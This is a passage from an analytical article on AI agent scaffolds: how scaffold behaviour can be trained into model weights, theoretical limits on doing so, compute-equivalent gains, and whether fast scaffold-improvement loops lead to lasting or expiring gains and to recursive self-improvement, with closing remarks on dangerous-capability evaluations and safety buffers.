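For example, some spreadsheet tasks come with a few cells filled in as examples. The improved scaffold compares the files before and after the agent's edits and stops the agent from finishing if it has overwritten an example. The guiding agent can't open the student's files, but it can see whether the student has compared them. If the student hasn't, the guiding agent replaces its final answer with a script that does. The check and its result then become part of the trace, so the student can learn to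 run the check itself.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the guiding agent for these scores, and Qwen3.5-9B was the student. The chemistry tasks come from USPTO, which Kim and colleagues also used.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, minimal scaffold | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Untrained, improved scaffold | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| Trained separately for each test, minimal scaffold | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |
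| One model trained for all three, minimal scaffold | 47.0% | 39.3% | 21.0% | 35.8% |

Separate training raised the average by 21 points. The student used 27–87% fewer input tokens than the untrained model in the improved scaffold and scored 2.6 points higher, but that lead could easily be due to chance because the tests contain only 100 spreadsheet tasks, 56 AppWorld scenarios and 100 chemistry tasks.

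The trained student also had practice that the untrained model in the comparison didn't. When Ye and colleagues trained the student on its own successes in the minimal scaffold, without any guidance, its AppWorld score rose to 50.0%. That was slightly above the untrained model's score in the improved scaffold, so most of the AppWorld gain didn't require the scaffold. The same practice added nothing on spreadsheets and only two points on chemistry, so the guidance seems to have been essential for those tasks.

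A strong teacher alone wasn't enough. Training on GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs in the minimal scaffold lowered the spreadsheet score to 20% and left chemistry at 12%. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the student's work without the private guidance, the scores were 28% on spreadsheets and 11% on chemistry.

On chemistry, the student kept 18 of the 26 points the improved scaffold added. This scaffold also contained facts about reactions and a program for generating candidate answers, so Ye and colleagues think that working habits are easier to train into a model than deep knowledge of a field. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 94% of the tokens in the chemistry training responses, compared with 13% for AppWorld, so the chemistry result is closer to copying a stronger model than to learning a scaffold's behaviour.

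Ye and colleagues also identified 28 behaviours that the untrained model showed on certain tasks only with the improved scaffold. The student showed these behaviours without the scaffold in 82% of cases on average. It checked chemical structures with a program in all 60 relevant cases, but retrieved complete lists of results, page by page, in only 21 of 53. The average probably overstates the effect of training somewhat, because the researchers chose tasks on which the untrained model had not shown the behaviour in one run, and it might have done so in another.

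The student was tested in the same minimal scaffold it had trained in, so it is unclear how well the behaviour it learned would work in others. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, found little sign of transfer when they trained Qwen3-8B in four coding scaffolds. Two versions of the training raised its average score in those scaffolds by an estimated 0.48 and 0.77 points. In a minimal scaffold not used in training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither distinguishable from zero. But the gains in the training scaffolds were tiny, so there was little to transfer.

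### The guiding agent without any training

In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues used the guiding agent to help stronger models as they worked, without changing their weights. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and each acted as its own guide. The average score was 68.6% in the minimal scaffold, 78.1% with the improved scaffold's code, and 81.1% with the guiding agent. A guiding agent without the private guidance reached 69.2%, so a second look at each response explains little of the gain.

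The scaffold's improvements were based on Qwen3.5-9B's failures, so its scores with the larger, stronger models also show which gains carried over. The table gives the points gained from the scaffold's code and, in brackets, the share of errors it removed.

| Model | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.0 (12%) | 21.4 (29%) | 26.0 (30%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0 (4%) | 16.1 (64%) | 25.0 (36%) |
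| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.0 (6%) | −1.8 (−50%) | 16.0 (32%) |

The spreadsheet scaffold mostly taught careful procedure, and it was almost useless to the stronger models. The chemistry scaffold, which also supplied knowledge and specialised tools, removed about a third of the errors for all three. (GPT-5.6 Sol's loss on AppWorld is a single scenario.)

Ye and colleagues claim that a guiding agent adapts better than code when the model changes, because code contains fixed assumptions about how a model behaves, while an agent can decide when the guidance applies. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by replacing a model with its successor. On the chemistry test, the guiding agent beat the code by 4 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and by 1 point with GPT-5.6 Sol. It lost by 1 point with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and by 12 with Qwen3.6-35B, whose corrections often did harm. A guide therefore needs to be fairly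 capable, but these results don't show that its advantage keeps growing as it becomes more capable. The guiding agent took about 2.4 times as long per chemistry task as the minimal scaffold.

### Why each step can be easy and the whole computation hard

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) examines whether some scaffolds do something that a student model of limited size could not learn, however good its training. Its example is finding a route through a network of one-way links. Checking whether one link exists takes only a table lookup, but deciding whether any route leads from *s* to *t* may require combining a great many of these checks.

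A scaffold can work out which places in a network are reachable from a starting point, using a model that only looks up links. It keeps a list of the places it has reached, asks which links lead out of them, adds the new places and repeats. With *N* places, this takes at most *N*² questions and memory proportional to *N*. The student model, which is trained to replace the scaffold, has to read the whole network and answer without it.

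The theorem says that no student of a certain kind can answer correctly for every network. It makes these assumptions:

- The student has a fixed number of layers, however large the network is. Its width can grow, but only polynomially, and its numerical precision is limited.
- Its chain of thought is short. For an input of length *n*, it has at most about *c* log₂(*n* + 1) tokens, where *c* is a constant.
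- It has no tools or outside memory.
- A widely believed but unproven conjecture, NL ⊈ TC⁰, is true. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that can take a majority vote. NL contains those that a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory, and route-finding is one of the hardest problems in NL.

Earlier work had shown that a fixed-depth transformer, the type of network behind language models, stays within TC⁰ if it answers immediately. Gai and colleagues use a known argument to show that this remains true with a short chain of thought. If the chain has *c* log₂ *n* tokens, each from an alphabet of *A* symbols, there are about *A*<sup>*c* log₂ *n*</sup> = *n*<sup>*c* log₂ *A*</sup> possible chains, which is polynomial in *n*. A circuit could check them all in parallel with only two extra layers. If the student could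 solve route-finding, TC⁰ would therefore contain all of NL, contrary to the conjecture.

A network of 1,000 places has a table of a million entries. With *c* = 1, the student gets about 20 tokens, while the scaffold may make up to a million queries. But the theorem is about networks that grow without limit, so a student could still give correct answers for every network up to some size, or for most large ones. The scaffold's power in this example also comes almost entirely from its search program, which could read the table without a model.

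### Nested brackets, Sokoban and competition maths

Gai and colleagues also trained small transformers, with two layers and about 0.68 million parameters, on two tasks. One was to write 64 brackets of four kinds so that every bracket closes correctly. The other was to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target, on a five-by-five grid.

They used two search scaffolds. The first lets the model propose a step and then retracts it with probability

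max(*ε*, 1 − *V*<sub>after</sub> / *V*<sub>before</sub>)

where *V* is the model's chance of finishing correctly from that point and *ε* is a small minimum. A step that halves the chance of success is therefore retracted about half the time. The second scaffold, used only on Sokoban, is A* search. It keeps a queue of positions and explores the most promising one first, considering only the two moves the model rates most likely.

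With A*, the model solved 99% of Sokoban puzzles like those it had trained on and 98% of a set with mostly longer solutions. Student models of the same size couldn't match either scaffold. Those trained from scratch on scaffold traces did worse than the original model, and those that started from the original model did about as well as it had. Training for longer, or on 20,000 traces instead of 1,000, made little difference.

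Larger students did better. On Sokoban, the gap to A* shrank from 65 points to 13 as the student grew. The largest students overtook the backtracking scaffold. A simpler scaffold for the bracket task, which deletes the last four brackets when a checker finds a mistake, was easier to imitate. On familiar sequences, the original model scored 94.7%, the best student 97.0%, and the scaffold with a perfect checker 99.6%. But on sequences with unfamiliar bracket frequencies, the student scored only 68.0%, against 87.3% for the scaffold.

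The theorem doesn't explain these failures, because the A* student wrote out its whole search before giving a plan, which is much more than a short chain of thought, and the puzzles had a fixed size. The experiments show instead that tiny models are bad at imitating a long search. In one version of the backtracking comparison, the researchers estimated *V* from a single sample when they generated the training traces, but from 1,000 samples for evaluation, so the student seems to have learned from a worse teacher than the one it had to match.

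The pattern also appeared with a pretrained model on competition maths. Gai and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B write many solutions and then combine them in stages. With 85 calls it scored 43.6%, while a student trained to produce the whole process in one response levelled off near 36%. Training more of the student's parameters hardly helped, but a 4-billion-parameter student beat the teacher. The larger student may have had the capacity to imitate the scaffold, or it may have been better at maths.

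Some traces are also too long to train on. With QED-Nano, a small model built for writing proofs, the only version of this scaffold that clearly helped used 40 calls and about 1.4 million tokens, but the model's context window holds only 262,000 tokens.

### Can a reasoning model run the loop itself?

The theorem doesn't rule out current reasoning models running the search themselves, because they write long chains of thought and can use tools. Its argument requires short chains, since the number of possible chains grows too fast to check once they are longer.

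Two other papers support the objection. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions about the architecture, transformers with a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, including route-finding. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) reports tests on random networks of 5 to 35 places. Trained transformers determined whether a route existed with perfect accuracy at every size when their chain of thought was roughly as long as the list of links.

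Gai and colleagues found a similar result in their own arithmetic experiment. They trained a three-layer model to write only the first part of a 20-step calculation before giving the answer. Without a scaffold, the model did badly when it wrote only a few steps, but it matched the scaffold when it wrote 19 or 20.

These results show that a long chain can be sufficient, but not that training will teach a model to produce the right one. The A* students had room to write out their search and still failed. Long chains also use tokens and can exceed the context window, while a scaffold can store its list of visited places exactly, outside the model.

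The theorem matters even less in practice when a model has tools. A model with a command line can write a ten-line search program and run it, so it doesn't have to represent the search in its weights. The model then designs the loop itself, but it still needs somewhere to run the program and a way to get the result back.

### What training can take over

Zhao and colleagues sort scaffolds by whether the student could, in principle, reproduce the benefit from the question and what it already knows. Together with Harness-Zero and the theorem, their distinction suggests this division:

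| What the scaffold supplies | Can training replace it? |
|---|---|
| Working habits, such as planning or inspecting a file before editing it | Largely |
| Knowledge of a field | Partly, depending on the model and the training data |
| A search made of many small steps | Only if the model has enough capacity or can write enough steps |
| Current information, running code, changes to files | No, but training can teach the model when and how to use the tools |
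| Enforced limits on what the agent may do | No |

Real scaffolds combine a procedure with extra information, so Zhao and colleagues suggest a test before training. A developer removes the extra information that the scaffold has during training, such as reference solutions or stored cases, and checks how much of the scaffold's gain remains. If most of the gain remains, the scaffold mainly supplies a procedure, and training is likely to work.

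A scaffold's behaviour can also be trained in without changing the model's weights. *Latent Harness* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) adds small learned shifts to the model's internal signals, using 0.03–0.05% as many parameters as the model itself. The shifts recovered the scaffold's gain in 8 of 10 preregistered settings without adding any text to the prompt. A developer can also adjust their strength or turn them off, which is harder with a change to the weights.

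Limits on the agent are in the last row because training only makes a behaviour more likely. The spreadsheet scaffold's code compared the files every time the agent tried to finish. After training, the student protected the filled-in cells in 24 of the 26 cases where the untrained model had needed the scaffold to do so. That is a good result for spreadsheet quality, but a permission check that failed in 2 of 26 cases would be too unreliable to use.

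## What expiring gains mean for fast improvement loops

AI systems can improve themselves through two loops. In the *scaffold-level loop*, a system repeatedly edits and tests the scaffold around a fixed model. In the *weight-level loop*, it helps to train new weights, for example by producing training data or doing some of the research. The scaffold-level loop is much faster, since a Meta-Harness search takes hours and new models arrive months apart. But a new model can make a scaffold edit useless, whereas Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as long-term consolidation that spreads a gain across many tasks. How much the scaffold-level loop achieves in the long run depends on which gains survive each release and whether those that expire leave anything else behind.

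### Measuring scaffolds in training compute

To compare the two loops, researchers need a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the *compute-equivalent gain*, which they calculated in four steps:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation *C* and measure its score.
2. Add the technique and measure the score again.
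3. Estimate the training computation *C′* that a model without the technique would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

A gain of 5 means that a scaffold helps a model as much as five times the training computation would. Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results and ran no experiments. Most estimates were above 5 and many were above 20. The last column of the table shows how many times more computation each answer needed.

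| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two other tests | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on several tests | Up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |
| A trained verifier that picks from 100 solutions | Over 26 on maths word problems | 200 times |

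These estimates come from models of 2020 to 2023 and depend heavily on which models the researchers compared. The chain-of-thought figure came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size, so scaling up looked less useful than it should have and prompting looked more useful by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with different models on less mathematical tasks, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven datasets. On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the estimate meaningless.

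The method also fails for many agents. A model without a scaffold can't browse the web no matter how much it is trained, so *C′* doesn't exist for web-browsing agents. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimate for most of the scaffolds they reviewed.

Where a gain has been estimated as a multiple of training computation, it can be converted into a rough lead time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. Together, these amount to a 12- to 15-fold annual increase in effective computation. At that rate, newer models would catch up with a tenfold gain in ten or eleven months, and with a fivefold gain in seven or eight. Medprompt's lead lasted about ten months, but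 several coding scaffolds lost theirs sooner.

This calculation doesn't show how much of a gain will last, because a technique can be worth more or less to a larger model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) handles the same problem in training methods by replacing the single number with a function *f*(*C*), whose value can vary with scale.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later estimated how much more training computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, using a curve fitted to the training computation and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. A comparison of Claude models suggested that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, but this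 assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Epoch AI considers all these estimates highly uncertain.

Part of that gain is in the weights rather than the scaffold. There seems to be no later compute-equivalent estimate for agent scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues measured savings in price instead, and they say they don't have enough data over time to tell how scaffolds have improved.

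### A simple model of accumulating and expiring gains

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Between one release and the next, developers or their agents make *n* improvements to a scaffold, each worth *d*. When the new model arrives, a fraction *r* of the accumulated gain survives. If *S<sub>k</sub>* is the accumulated gain just before release *k*, then

*S*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *nd* + *rS<sub>k</sub>*

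For 0 ≤ *r* < 1, this approaches *nd* / (1 − *r*). With *n* = 10, *d* = 1 and *r* = 0.3, the limit is 14.3, and near that limit the gain falls to about 4.3 at each release. The table shows the gain just before each release, with one column for what remains just after it.

| Generation | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.3, after release | *r* = 1 | 3 in 10 gains permanent, the rest expire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
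| 1 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 3.9 | 20 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 13.9 | 4.2 | 30 | 16 |
| 4 | 10 | 14.2 | 4.3 | 40 | 19 |
| 5 | 10 | 14.3 | 4.3 | 50 | 22 |
| Limit | 10 | 14.3 | 4.3 | None | None |

The columns that use a single *r* rest on these assumptions:

- Every improvement is worth the same, however many came before it.
- All gains sit on one scale, where they add up and mean the same for old and new models. Percentage points would break this assumption near the ceiling of a test.
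- Each generation allows the same number of improvements.
- Every gain loses the same fraction at every release, whatever its type or age.
- Work on the scaffold has no effect on the next model.

Suppose each new model also improves performance by *g*. With *r* = 0.3, total performance eventually rises by *g* per generation, as it would without scaffold work. A loop that runs twice as fast and makes 20 improvements doubles the limit to 28.6 but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. The scaffold adds to long-run growth only if *r* = 1, in which case growth is *g* + 10 per generation for the original loop.

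The assumption about equal losses matters most. In the last column, three of every ten improvements last forever and seven expire at the next release. Retention at the first release is 30%, as in the column for *r* = 0.3, so the two columns are identical for the first two generations. After that, the *r* = 0.3 column levels off, while the last column keeps rising by 3 per generation. Nearly all the measurements of retention so far cover a single change of model, so they can't distinguish these two cases.

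Assuming a constant *d* is probably too optimistic. If each improvement within a generation were worth half as much as the one before, ten improvements would be worth 2.0 in total, and so would a hundred. Almost all the gain would come from the first few rounds, so running the loop faster would hardly help.

### How temporary gains could have lasting effects

The assumption that scaffold work doesn't affect the next model may also be wrong. A model in a good scaffold can produce better answers than it would alone, and developers can train a later model on those answers. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the researchers trained the models on the correct ones. This extra training used about 0.04% as much computation as the original training, and it improved the smallest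 model more than switching to one with 22 times as much training. The comparison would have been less favourable if the models had already had extra training on code.

The interpreter was an important part of the method. In a separate test, a small model trained on a larger model's solutions improved from 7.5% to 38.2% when the interpreter had removed incorrect solutions, but only to 21.5% when it hadn't. Harness-Zero and similar experiments also moved some scaffold behaviour into a model's weights.

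This route would fail on tasks where nobody can easily identify the good answers. The data is also most useful if the old model in its scaffold can still do things that the new model wouldn't learn from its ordinary training. Scaffolds have often kept their lead for only a few months, so much of the data may not meet this condition. The experiments trained fairly small existing models, so they are weak evidence about whether such data improves the next leading model.

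A scaffold could also speed up the research behind the next model, and the discoveries would remain useful after the scaffold had expired. For example, if algorithms normally become three times as efficient in a year, and a scaffold makes that progress 10% faster for one year, they become 3<sup>1.1</sup> ≈ 3.35 times as efficient. The algorithms would then be about 12% more efficient than they would otherwise have been, even if developers stopped using the scaffold.

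There is a lot of evidence that AI helps researchers, but little of it isolates the effect of the scaffold. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic survey in which staff reported roughly a fourfold increase. Anthropic also reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. People may overestimate their own productivity, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. All these figures also combine the effects of the model and the scaffold.

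Faster coding won't speed up research much if researchers are mainly waiting for experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. If progress depends on that computation, an experiment whose code an agent writes in an hour instead of a day may just start waiting for computation sooner. Attempts to estimate how well extra labour can replace experimental computation have been inconclusive.

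Reusable tools and tests are the route with the least direct evidence. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, saved working programs for simple actions in a library and combined them into programs for harder ones. Davidson and colleagues report that it collected more items than earlier agents in the same number of interactions, but this comparison doesn't show whether a newer model would still benefit from the library. Gundlach and colleagues think scaffolds are more likely to stay important, but they mention that future models might instead write whatever tools they need on the spot. An old library would then save some time and tokens but add no new ability.

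Tests seem more likely to last, at least those that record what users want. Developers can also use them to reward a model during training, so a test written for a scaffold could later improve the model's weights. But a test stops guiding improvement once every new model passes it, and a faulty test can reward the wrong changes. A loop that optimised for SWE-bench's faulty tests, for instance, would have favoured changes that satisfied the mistakes in them.

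EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could modify its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues point out that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. A modern improvement loop that can't judge its own changes would also depend on a person to judge them, however quickly it proposed them.

A scaffold could also have a lasting effect through revenue. If it makes a product more useful, the company may earn more money to spend on chips and data for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in their theory but expect the larger economic ones to be slow.

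### Whether scaffold improvement accelerates or runs out

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Both predictions are about machines that create new machines or models, and editing a scaffold would be only one part of that work.

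Scaffolds could contribute a lot if better models are also better at improving and using them. Davidson and colleagues noted that larger models often benefited more from techniques such as chain-of-thought, and predicted that new techniques would become usable as models grew. In the illustrative model, this means that *n* or *d* rises with each generation. If *n* doubled each generation, the gain before each release would eventually double each time too, even with *r* = 0.3. Rapid growth therefore doesn't require old scaffolds to remain useful, as long as each new model can quickly build a much better one.

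There are other reasons to think the improvements will run out. Davidson and colleagues thought that some techniques, such as taking a majority vote, might give a one-time gain and have no much better version left to find. They also suspected that combining several techniques on one task would give less than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues think developers may converge on the best available designs and then make little further progress, although they expect scaffolds to remain important. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that multi-agent set-ups will become very common but are unlikely to keep relying on elaborate prompts. The gain would then come from the model's weights instead of the scaffold.

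Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, offer a way to test the larger claim. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI systems can make AI progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training computation. More capable AI raises research productivity, which improves algorithms, which makes the next AI more capable. The process accelerates if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

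return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale, adds about 6.5 points. The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

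To estimate the actual figure, they used the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and a fourfold increase in productivity at the end, as Anthropic's staff reported, which means productivity rose about 9% per point. They conclude that current feedback is too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that it seems to be getting stronger and could soon pass the threshold.

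This conclusion depends on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when post-training is included. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. But they think the fourfold increase is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold increase would mean only about 4% per point, below both thresholds. So on these figures their conclusion fails only if algorithmic progress is near the top of the published estimates and the staff's own assessment is about right.

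The calculation also doesn't separate models from scaffolds. Claude Code came out alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic improved the scaffold over the same period. The calculation therefore counts any productivity gain from a better scaffold as an effect of better models, so the 9% may be too high for the models alone.

Cunningham and colleagues think temporary "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will help more with some parts of model development than others. They expect larger boosts where results are cheap to check, and one of their examples is elicitation, which is much of what scaffolds do. Suppose a system depends on two processes with efficiencies *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>, and their computing costs add up:

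1 / *A* = 1 / *A*<sub>1</sub> + 1 / *A*<sub>2</sub>

If both processes start with an efficiency of 1, overall efficiency is 0.5. Making the second process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency to 0.91, and no further improvement to that process can raise it above 1. A fast scaffold-level loop could produce a similar quick gain and then stall until the other process improved.

### Short-lived gains can still be large

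Scaffold improvements can be large even if they don't last, though people sometimes call them "shallow", which can mean either small or short-lived. In the illustrative model with *r* = 0, no gains survive a release, but the system is still 10 units better just before each one. A fast loop also reaches that level earlier. If the ten improvements arrive evenly between releases, the average gain over the period is about 5, but if they all arrive on the first day, it is close to 10. A small improvement that survives every release can still eventually matter more than a large one that keeps disappearing.

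The distinction matters for safety because a dangerous ability can cause harm even if it doesn't last long. One agent from 2023 combined GPT-4 with web search and laboratory equipment, and could plan and carry out the synthesis of several chemicals. Davidson and colleagues worry that further improvements of this kind could help people make weapons. Many more people can use such techniques than can train a model. Any extra training a technique required typically took less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model.

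A scaffold gain expires only for people who switch to the new model. Anyone who can still run the old model with its scaffold keeps the full gain. Gundlach and colleagues say that a stolen scaffold is more dangerous if it works well with many models. A scaffold that depends on a particular model is less useful to a thief who doesn't have that model, so the scaffolds that transfer worst may also be the least dangerous if stolen.

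Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models for dangerous abilities with the best techniques available and treating the result as a lower bound. They also suggest a *safety buffer*, which means introducing protections before a model reaches the dangerous level. In the illustrative model with *r* = 0.3, a release-day test using every surviving improvement would find a scaffold gain of 4.3. By the next release the gain would be 14.3, so the buffer would have to cover the 10 units added in between. The buffer would need to be just as large if no gains survived from one model to the next, because its size depends on how much people can add to a model after the test.
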